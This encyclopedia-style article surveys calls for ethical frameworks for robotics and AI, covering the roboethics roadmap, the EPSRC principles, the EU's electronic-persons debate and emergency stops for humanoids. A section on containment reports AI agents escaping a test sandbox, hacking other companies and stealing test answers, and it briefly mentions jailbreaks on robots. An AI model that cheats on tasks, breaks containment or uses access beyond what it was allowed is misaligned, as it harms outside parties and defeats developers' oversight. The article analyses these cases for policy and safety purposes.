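# Calls for an ethical framework for robotics and AI before systems become hard to control

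## What a call for an ethical framework is, and who makes one

An ethical framework for robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated set of values and duties for the people who build, sell or use them, with or without legal force. Scientists, technology executives and robot manufacturers have asked for one for more than twenty years. Most of them want the rules soon because they expect the machines to become harder to control. Their requests otherwise have little in common. In 2004, Gianmarco Veruggio, who probably coined the word "roboethics", and his colleague Fiorella Operto hoped for a public debate that would teach people the good uses of robots and prevent the bad ones. The 463 experts who signed an open letter in October 2026 wanted developers to keep AI models with strong hacking abilities off outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models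 Cut Off From Internet*.

A call is a public appeal in which named people or bodies ask others to adopt rules, or adopt rules for themselves. It goes further than a warning, which only identifies a danger. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could supersede humans, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI our "biggest existential threat". As quoted in *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018), neither man said what anyone should do about the danger.

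### Robots, embodied AI and frontier models

Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, before the machines existed, taking it from a Czech term for forced labour (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026). Engineers use it for a machine that acts in the physical world with some independence from its operator. Most robots at work are industrial arms that repeat movements a person has programmed, and about five million of them are in use. Service robots, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and hospital delivery carts, do useful work outside industrial automation, partly or wholly on their own.

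Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine body. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as an overlap between two older technologies, such as a factory arm, which has a body but little ability to reason, and a chatbot, which can plan and converse but has no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. But the practical difference is real, because an embodied system can hit, cut or drop someone directly.

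A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. Examples in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Zvi noted in his newsletter, *AI #195*. These models are software, but Rachman and colleagues report that general-purpose frontier models have become surprisingly good at running robots. One design, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and predicts a motor command one small piece at a time, much as a chatbot produces text. Robots that run on such models also inherit their weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have already used "jailbreaks", inputs that make a language model ignore its safety training, on commercial robots. A call about AI software may therefore bear on robots even when its signatories never mention them.

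The appeals often mention two kinds of robot. A humanoid robot has roughly human form, usually with two arms and often two legs. A general-purpose robot is sold for many tasks, and the buyer can adapt it to uses the maker did not choose. Humanoids are still few, but their numbers are growing fast. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a Chinese official expected output in China alone to exceed 100,000 in 2026. The two forecasts differ, but both imply a steep rise.

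### A framework beside a law, a standard and a rule inside the machine

Suppose a family buys a humanoid robot to help an elderly man out of bed each morning. The robot weighs about 70 kilograms, the figure used in Mint's column *All alone with a robot*, and supports much of his weight with its arms. Four kinds of rules are relevant to that lift, and people often conflate them in public discussion.

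Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, machines must pass safety tests before they can go on sale. The tests cover requirements for materials, emergency stops and the risk of trapping a person, among other things. Outside evaluators, known as notified bodies, check the results.

A technical safety standard is narrower and more exact. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers service robots. Its subjects include sensor reliability, handling uncertainty and using several senses to verify a decision. An engineer would consult it on how the robot should confirm its grip before it bears the man's weight. Such a standard is not binding until a law or contract refers to it.

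Other rules are built into the machine. A robot constitution is a list of written rules that the AI model controlling the robot is told to follow. One rule might forbid lifting anyone who has refused. Such a rule places no duty on any person. It is part of the product, like the motors, and whether it works is an engineering question. Jim Torresen of the University of Oslo, who wrote the 2018 review, makes the same distinction between the ethical awareness that engineers need and the ethical decisions that an autonomous system would have to make itself.

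The ethical framework covers questions the other three leave open, such as whether the manufacturer may advertise the robot as a replacement for the visiting nurse, whether the man himself has to agree or his daughter's signature is enough, and who is responsible if he falls. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. In a bedroom, one of those mistakes could cause a broken hip.

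An ethical rule can also become a mandatory standard. In December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed to turn ethical requirements for humanoids into a mandatory national standard, which would, among other things, require robots to get a user's explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ministry was asking for comments on whether to begin drafting, with 18 months allowed for each standard in the package. Some less careful coverage treated the proposal as a set of draft rules.

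### Five things a proposal must settle

Whatever its form, a proposal has to answer five questions before anyone can act on it:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What does it protect?
3. What must those people do, or refrain from doing?
4. When does the duty start?
5. Who enforces it?

A proposal for the robot in the bedroom could bind the manufacturer, protect the man from injury, require an off switch that works without an app or a voice command, take effect before the first sale and leave enforcement to a product-safety agency. An incident at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing shows why the switch matters. A humanoid lost its remote connection and fell, and technicians had to pin it down to turn it off, according to the columnist in Mint. Changing any one of these terms, for example by binding the family instead of the manufacturer, would make it a different proposal.

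Calls differ in whom they would bind and what they would protect. TRT World's *Autonomous weapons systems* describes a 2018 pledge in which thousands of researchers and organisations bound only themselves, promising not to help build killer robots. The Chinese ministry would assign responsibilities to developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. A call may seek to protect one person's dignity, other companies' computers or the survival of humanity, and calls tend to demand more when more is at stake.

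A call can be vaguest on the third question. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for international red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are forbidden whatever the benefit. They wanted the lines in operation by the end of 2026 but did not say what the lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out. Leaving this open probably made the statement easier to sign.

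A duty can begin when a condition is met rather than on a set date. Chinese and Western scientists recommended compulsory registration for models above a capability threshold, in the statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. This is a trigger rule, which people agree on in advance and which takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event. A conditional prohibition instead applies from the start and lapses once stated conditions hold. According to CyberScoop, the signatories of an October 2025 statement wanted a ban of this type on superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

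Enforcement is the most common gap. Six large technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 with no formal mechanism behind it, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, which makes it a voluntary commitment that no authority can enforce. Scientists have sometimes proposed creating such an authority. In 2024, one group called for national AI authorities and eventually an international body to ensure that states adopt registration, disclosure and "tripwires", as Fortune (2024) reported.

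### Who makes the calls

Academic scientists know how learning systems work and which methods of control have succeeded in published research, but they know much less about what happens inside companies. The scientists who wrote in October 2026 relied on security failures that the companies had disclosed themselves. They asked for compulsory reporting of such failures, which suggests they had no other way to learn about them. Most of them have no product to sell, but they stand to gain influence and research money, and an international body advised by AI experts could give them work. They also risk losing credibility if the danger does not appear.

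They also disagree among themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the October letter. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Surveys do not settle the dispute. Researchers who answered a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the chance that superintelligence would have a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But only 170 of the 549 people invited answered, and *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* adds that experts' forecasts are often wrong.

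Technologists at AI companies, unlike academics, can observe unreleased models and accidents directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month leading staff at several AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to slow development, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want an immediate pause but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party. Employees who sign such a letter may put their careers at risk, while executives have to consider their investors and their company's lead over its rivals.

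Those investors complicate the executives' appeals. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that a group including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accused Anthropic of using an image of safety to attract money and staff. The accusation came shortly before the company's share sale in November 2026, which it expected to raise more than $64 billion. According to The Decoder, LeCun has called it "intellectually dishonest" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn of dangerous AI while building it. Companies that call for rules may also get the chance to write them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill under which a government order to halt a model's training would expire after 45 days unless officials proved their whole case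 again. These accounts come from critics, and a company's warning may be true even if the company profits from it.

Who signed these appeals is better evidence than their motives. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, but all the major ones signed that year's Statement on AI Risk, which warned of human extinction and requested no restrictions. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the lists of signatories. In 2025 senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the red-lines statement, but their chief executives did not. Amodei's September 2026 appeal to slow the industry down is at least a partial exception, though it is easier for a company to ask for a slowdown that also holds back its competitors than for one it must bear alone.

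Robot manufacturers know how their machines fall, how hard they grip and what customers do with them after the sale. In 2022 six robotics firms, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, opposed mounting weapons on general-purpose robots (Alvy, 2022, *Carta abierta pidiendo, casi suplicando, que no se incorporen armas*). Firms that hope to sell into homes value public trust, and a shared rule can protect that trust from the least scrupulous firms. But such rules also lose them business, whether from armies or from lonely people. Manufacturers also help write the rules for their own industry. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are among the main drafters of the proposed Chinese ethics standard, and a UBTECH brand had launched a humanoid with a full head of hair only months before the ministry proposed to limit emotional companionship. Because rule-makers can't easily do without manufacturers' knowledge,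 they need to watch how commercial interests shape the rules.

### Whom the callers address

Governments, the United Nations and standards bodies mostly receive these calls rather than make them, because they can supply the enforcement that the callers lack, though they often decline to. The organisers of the red-lines statement timed it for the UN General Assembly, while the US government was complaining in its AI Action Plan of "burdensome regulations" from international efforts. Days before the October 2026 letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the existing AI Act was sufficient for rogue AI systems. Standards bodies are more willing but have less power. The engineers' association IEEE has published standards on transparency, bias and human well-being, but they are all voluntary.

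Public authorities sometimes call for an ethical framework themselves. In 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission for civil law rules on robotics. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese regulators and industry experts asked for ethical boundaries on companion robots. Industry groups can also appeal to states. Five Shanghai organisations recommended a global governance framework when they published guidelines for humanoids in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Laws of Robotics* (2024).

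| Date | Callers | Addressee | Kind of request | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Roboticists at the first International Symposium on Roboethics | Fellow roboticists and the public | Debate on the use and abuse of robots | – |
| 2018 | Thousands of AI researchers and organisations | Themselves | Pledge not to help build killer robots | TRT World |
| October 2022 | Six robotics firms | The robotics industry | No weapons on general-purpose robots | Alvy |
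| Early 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | AI developers | Six-month pause on advanced AI research | The Decoder |
| July 2024 | Five Shanghai organisations | Makers of humanoids; other countries | Risk controls and a global governance framework | OODA Loop |
| September 2025 | More than 200 public figures and scientists | Governments | International red lines by the end of 2026 | Transformer |
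| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures | Governments and AI developers | Conditional prohibition on superintelligence | CyberScoop |
| July 2026 | Chinese industry experts and regulators | The humanoid robot industry | Ethical boundaries for companion robots | China Daily |
| July 2026 | Staff at large AI companies | US government | Slower AI development | ABC11 |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, joined by Sam Altman of OpenAI | The AI industry | Slower development while safety measures advance | ABC Color |
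| October 2026 | More than 400 scientists and AI experts | AI developers and governments | Containment of cyber-capable models; an international body | CNA |

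## Three meanings of "hard to control"

A warning that machines are becoming hard to control can mean that a person cannot stop or correct a machine while it runs, that a developer cannot predict or contain what its system does, or that a society can no longer change a technology it depends on. Appeals often conflate these meanings. For example, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on slowing development. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* summarises the letter as warning of both research that moves too fast for people to oversee and finished systems that are difficult to control. Either problem can occur without the other. Slow research, for example, can still produce a dangerous system.

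| Problem | Who lacks control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The person beside the machine | Once a fault begins, can that person bring the machine to a safe state before it does harm? |
| Containment | The developer | Does the system do only what the developer listed beforehand, or, failing that, does a barrier keep the surprise from reaching anyone outside? |
| Dependence | The society | Having decided to change or withdraw the technology, can people do so by a date they set and at a cost they accept? |

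A technology can be hard to control in some of these senses but not others. A car stops when the driver brakes, and its maker knows fairly well what it will do, but a city built around cars cannot give them up in a year.

### Acting before the harm is done

The stopping test comes down to a sum of times:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to settle < time until harm*

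If the humanoid that helps the elderly man out of bed loses its grip while he is half a metre above the floor, he lands in about a third of a second. His daughter, standing next to the robot with her hand near the switch, has barely begun to react by then.

The classic statement of this worry is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the popular assumption that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His evidence was an IBM program that played checkers. It used records of past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener accepted that people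 can in principle work out why a machine behaves as it does, but he warned that they might do so only long after it has finished its task.

A switch is therefore not enough, because the operator also needs to know in time that something is wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. With a machine that handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine is running, they had better be sure beforehand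 that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intention it appears to have belongs to its programmer or follows from the programmer's rules. He held to this position in later writing. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them blamed the computer for human failings.

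Samuel's reply largely misses Wiener's argument, which requires only that a machine reach consequences of its rules before the programmer has worked them out. The machine doesn't need a will. Samuel's own program beat him even though he had written every rule. His point about responsibility is stronger. If a machine's purposes come from people, the bad ones do too, and it makes sense for an ethical framework to place duties on designers. By 1981 he could also point to twenty years without the catastrophe Wiener feared, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Samuel himself observed, computers had mostly been used to store and process information, and the automatic factory was still not fully realised.

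### When the stop itself injures

Turning off a two-legged robot may not make it safe. Wiener, who worried about when to turn a machine off, assumed that doing so would help. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can stay in place without power if its brakes hold, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance and falls when they lose power. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. "It can fall over and crush you," said Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore. Manufacturers said they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but few of the machines have yet worked among people. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage.

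Engineers distinguish three types of stop, which the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines for machinery in general.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors at once | Yes | It falls |
| 1 | Comes to rest under power, then loses power | Yes | It can sit or kneel first, if its joints and balance control still work |
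| 2 | Comes to rest and keeps its power | No | It stays upright, but could move again |

The rules exclude category 2 from emergency use because a machine with live motors is still a hazard. That makes sense for most factory equipment, but for a humanoid it rules out the only stop that leaves the robot standing. A category 1 stop is a compromise, but it takes time and may fail if the fault is in the balance system itself. The robot in the bedroom also has to put the man down somewhere before it can kneel.

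Manufacturers have tried several ways around this. Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot weighing 176 pounds (about 80 kilograms) that first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint. If that fails, the company's founder told the reporter, the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting its robot's arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics low down. Nvidia has announced a safety system that reads sensor data about hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Such a system shortens the time needed to notice a hazard, the slowest step for human supervisors, but does not address what happens to an unbalanced robot afterwards. All three accounts come from companies with a product to sell.

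The older standards offer little help because most of them assume a robot that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing, as IEEE (2025) pointed out. The proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps: the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, the rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, does not apply in factories. Aaron Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, added that existing standards overlook untrained users.

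The International Organization for Standardization is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill part of this gap. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, explained in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the group based the definition on what happens when the power fails because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

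Work on the standard officially began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries have joined it. ISO (2026) registered the text as a committee draft in May, so the technical committee was still studying it. After the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft international standard, and a final draft then goes to a confirmation vote. Franklin expected publication around May 2028 and called that quick for a standard. In July 2026 ISO published test methods for how legged robots walk, but they measure performance, and the document expressly rules out using them to verify safety.

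ISO 25785-1, once finished, will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, leaving household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision of ISO 13482, still a proposal in May, covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that this leaves the complexities of people and robots working together unaddressed. The rules may therefore be least exact for robots used around the people who would have the most trouble getting out of the way if one fell.

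### A system that surprises its developer

The containment problem concerns what a developer knew and blocked before anyone tried to turn the system off. Control fails when the system does something its developer did not foresee and no barrier contains the effects. Unpredictability alone is not a failure of control. Samuel could not predict his program's moves, but nobody needed protection from them because the program could only move checkers.

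Both happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had removed the guardrails from two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, to test their hacking abilities in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models, running as agents that act without step-by-step instructions, looked for existing solutions to one of the tests instead of solving it themselves. Without being told to, they escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

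OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it out. The Center says the agents also hacked other companies and compromised data belonging to another company's customer. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April.

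According to Reuters, LeCun, who did not sign the scientists' letter of October 2026, thinks the incidents primarily reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. There are good reasons for this view. A sandbox that lets its contents reach the internet is badly built, and building better ones is ordinary security work. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the guardrails, so the episode is poor evidence of how the same models behave with their safeguards on. The damage appears to have been limited.

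The Center for AI Safety offers what amounts to a reply to LeCun, although it does not name him. It interprets the same events as misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it. It notes that AI models have long cheated to complete tasks, and that recent evaluations suggest GPT-5.6 Sol is especially prone to this. Stronger containment would have kept these agents in without changing what they tried to do. The group also expects computer security to take years to become strong enough to hold such models, while their abilities grow much faster. This forecast suits the group's case for slowing development, but two leading companies had already failed to notice escapes from their own tests.

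The two readings of the July break-in are compatible. LeCun's explains why the barrier failed, and the Center's explains why there was anything for it to stop. They differ about the future, which depends on whether engineers can improve containment as fast as models improve at getting out. Calling the break-in an engineering failure does not settle that question. Engineers learn from a collapsed bridge partly because the next bridge does not look for weaknesses in the new design, as a model may.

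### When a society can no longer change course

A technology is entrenched when so much depends on it that changing it is slow and costly. Fear of entrenchment is about as old as Wiener's article. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Sungook Hong, 2004) describes a decade of such warnings, which followed a rapid spread of automation. US manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The microbiologist René Dubos granted that, in theory, technology cannot escape human control, but thought that "in practice it is proceeding on an essentially independent course". The critic Lewis Mumford wanted people to cut back technical systems enough to leave room for human alternatives.

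Mumford also shows how easily the meanings are confused. One of his favourite examples was John Glenn's space flight, when the automatic controls began to malfunction and Glenn insisted on steering by hand. Glenn had a stopping problem and solved it with a working override, but a country whose factories, offices and power stations run on automatic control has no comparable override.

To see the difference, suppose that 100,000 humanoid home robots in one country each provide an hour of care a day. They do what their makers promised, and each has an off switch that lowers it safely to the floor. Doctors then find that old people cared for by robots go days without seeing anyone and decline faster, so parliament decides to bring back human carers. If a carer can fit five hours of visits into a working day, the country needs 20,000 more carers. With only 1,000 robots in use, it would have needed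 200, which a few agencies might have found within weeks.

Some problems with that fleet would be easier to fix than others. If the robots accept remote updates, the maker could change their behaviour overnight, for example so that they remind a daughter to visit. Replacing a weak wrist joint in every robot would take months. Training carers and persuading former carers to return would take years, and by then families may have moved further away because the robot made it possible. An early rule can keep this slowest problem from growing too large, but, as in the Collingridge dilemma, it has to come before anyone knows about the decline.

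Humanoids are nowhere near this point. In mid-2026 the US government banned imports of foreign-made humanoids, and the Center for AI Safety's account mentions Chinese threats of retaliation but no households losing help they relied on. Morgan Stanley researchers project a billion humanoids by 2050, according to Mint. Banks' forecasts of new markets deserve some suspicion, but even a small fraction of that number would make it much harder to extend a similar ban to robots already in use.

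### What a stop button can and cannot do

A stop button is the right place to start with the stopping problem. It needs to be combined with a sensor that reacts faster than a person and, for any robot that balances, a way to lower the robot safely. Where these aren't good enough, the robot needs a cage or a wheeled base. Software can have an equivalent of the stop button. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" the systems it covers.

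Such a law would have done little about the July break-in. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing, but for days it did not know. A shutdown also does not undo what a model has already done outside its developer's systems. One of Anthropic's models had uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, where it stays until someone removes it. To prevent containment failures, developers can isolate a model from outside networks before testing it, restrict what it can reach, watch for unexpected activity and let outsiders check the barriers.

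Dependence needs a different kind of preparation, because shutting the machines down would harm the people who rely on them. In the imagined country, every stop button works, but if parliament had them all pressed tonight, 100,000 people would have nobody to help them out of bed tomorrow. A government could prepare by limiting how fast a fleet grows, or by requiring care providers to keep enough human staff to take over.

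## Duties for the people who build robots

When roboticists began to write about ethics in the early 2000s, they treated the robot as a product and assigned duties to whoever designs, sells or uses it. A rule that care providers must keep enough human staff takes the same approach, since it places the duty on people rather than the robot. The main alternative came from the European Parliament, which suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might one day be liable for damages themselves.

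### The early texts

The World Robot Declaration, issued in Fukuoka, Japan, on 25 February 2004, expects next-generation robots to be partners that coexist with people, to assist them both physically and psychologically, and to contribute to a safe and peaceful society (as quoted in Veruggio, 2006, *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*). No manufacturer could break these expectations, because they are hopes about machines and assign no duties to anyone in particular.

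Veruggio's own project was more practical. EURON, a network of European robotics researchers, funded a meeting of almost a week in Genoa in early 2006, and more than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the roadmap that followed. They were troubled by timing, because nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science had all had to face the ethics of their work under pressure from shocking events or a worried public. Robotics had not yet had a scandal, and in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper about the project, Veruggio wanted the debate to begin before "grievous events" forced it on the field.

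Opinions on what a robot is ranged from a mere machine to a new species morally better than its human makers. The roadmap avoids that dispute by dealing only with the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users. It looks ten years ahead and leaves out robot consciousness and robot rights as premature.

The contributors wanted standards committees to work on technical and legal rules for humanoids, and their proposals still look sensible. Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Each robot should have a recorder like an aircraft's black box to document what it does, and an identification number like a car's. The contributors raised the problem of liability but did not propose a solution. Their list of difficulties with home robots includes unpredictable behaviour from machine learning and the question of who is liable when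 something goes wrong, but their recommendations for these robots concern safety standards, privacy and the mental health of lonely people.

South Korea came closest to an official national text. In March 2007 the BBC reported that the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy was preparing a Robot Ethics Charter with a team of five, including futurists and a science-fiction writer, and planned to release it that year. Another ministry was then predicting a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. A 2007 draft of the charter said that makers were to build robots that respect human dignity, users were not to abuse robots or modify them illegally, and robots were to obey people as friends and helpers.

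A 2008 South Korean law on promoting intelligent robots allows the government to issue such a charter, and defines it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. The charter was no longer meant to set duties for the robots themselves. The government does not appear to have gone beyond a draft, so accounts that present the charter as Korean policy overstate its status.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called for international guidelines in the journal *Science* in December 2008. According to Network Computing's *Robot Ethics Urged*, he cited robots already used with old people, such as Secom's My Spoon, which feeds them, and a Mitsubishi robot that reminds them to take their medicine. He worried that no international rules covered such robots apart from laws against negligence. Those laws help only after carelessness has caused an injury,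 so they do little for an old man whom a robot feeds safely for a year while nobody visits him.

Sharkey did not expect robots to become clever. In another paper of that year he saw "absolutely no evidence" that machines had grown more intelligent in three decades, and he thought the danger lay with the authorities who would control police robots. Later progress in AI has made his technical judgement outdated, but his case for early rules did not depend on it. In 2015 he and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which presses makers to resolve ethical problems before production rather than after release, and calls for laws to enforce this. Its first report, in 2017, dealt with sex robots, and the US congressman Dan Donovan drew on it for a bill against the distribution of child sex dolls.

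### Five principles from a British retreat

In September 2010 two British research councils, the EPSRC (engineering) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), invited roboticists to a retreat with lawyers, social scientists and people from industry and the arts. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the organisers seem to have wanted only a discussion. The government feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the final day writing rules.

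The councils put the results online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues later published them in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (2016). One of the faults in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics is that they try to bind the robots, so the group addressed its rules to people.

| Subject | The principle in plain words | An example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Do not design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | A guard robot with a built-in gun for a private buyer |
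| Responsibility | People are responsible, and robots are not. Design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and rights, including privacy | A care robot that sends recordings of a patient to a hospital day and night with no regard to her wishes |
| Safety | A robot is a product, so use design processes that assure its safety and security | A home robot whose maker never checked whether outsiders could hack it |
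| Honesty | A robot is a manufactured thing. Do not use deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and make its machine nature transparent | A toy that seems to have needs, so that an attached owner keeps spending money on it |
| Attribution | Anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot | A robot in a hospital corridor that nobody can trace to an owner |

The weapons principle started out stricter. Most of those present had pacifist sympathies and would have preferred that nobody could use a robot to kill. But armies already had armed robots, and the group decided that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a rule so clearly at odds with reality. Bryson has since defended the distinction between war and policing by arguing that police may kill only in self-defence, which a robot cannot claim because it has no self. This argument is incomplete,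 since police in many countries may also shoot to save somebody else.

The group found the honesty principle the hardest to word. A robot may give an impression of intelligence, but anyone who owns it or deals with it should be able to find out what it really is. Bryson gives the example of an owner who hires a house-sitter to keep the robot from being lonely. Some roboticists object that a companion robot has to deceive people to relieve their loneliness. Bryson answers that experiments could settle this, and she doubts they would support the objection, because people already become attached to fictional characters.

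To make clear who is responsible for a robot, the group preferred the British system for cars, which gives every car a registered keeper, to the one for dogs, whose owners did not have to register at the time. With a similar register for robots, an injured person could identify someone to approach first, even if a court later divided the blame between a designer and a user who had modified the machine. Boden and colleagues left open whether the register should cover all robots or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as robots that roam outside the house.

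The British Standards Institution incorporated the principles into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. Bryson also sees the same five ideas in the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. The two sets are closely alike on safety, transparency and accountability, but she acknowledges that the later set has a principle on human well-being in place of the rule on weapons.

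All five principles depend on treating robots like other manufactured goods. Bryson holds that a robot's maker should be responsible for it exactly as the maker of a car or power tool is, and that existing British law should therefore be adequate. Unlike a power tool, however, a robot may change its behaviour with use. *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics from the new far side*, a critique from a legal perspective, accepts that the principles suit present robots fairly well but finds them less suited to future ones, partly because they lack a clear and flexible definition of a robot. Boden and colleagues had noticed that robots may learn and adapt. They concluded that designers must sometimes think further ahead and that one or more humans would always be responsible, but they did not explain how a victim could prove which humans were responsible.

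### The argument for electronic persons

The European Parliament passed its robotics resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had steered it through. The resolution lists six liability options for the European Commission to examine. Five concern compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for people who pay into a fund, and a register of robots. The other is to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they cause.

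The reasoning, spread over the resolution's preamble, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some robots learn from their own experience after the sale, and so come to behave in ways that nobody chose or could predict.
2. Ordinary liability rules make someone pay only when a victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it.
3. When a robot of this kind injures somebody, there may be no such person.
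4. The victim would then receive nothing, which is unacceptable.
5. If the robot itself could owe damages, the victim would always have someone to claim from.

The second premise is the weakest. Since 1985 a European directive has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. French law makes the keeper of a dog pay if it bites someone, even unexpectedly, without treating the dog as a legal person.

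The Parliament considered the 1985 directive insufficient for robots that learn, with some reason. A victim had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. That defence fits behaviour a robot learns in use fairly well. This left a gap in what victims could prove, but it doesn't follow that the robot itself has to be liable.

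The fifth premise fails because a robot that owes damages can compensate a victim only with money that people have given it. The resolution was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It stated that, at least at the present stage, responsibility must lie with a human, and proposed that the longer a robot's training lasts, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

### The 2018 letter and the law that followed

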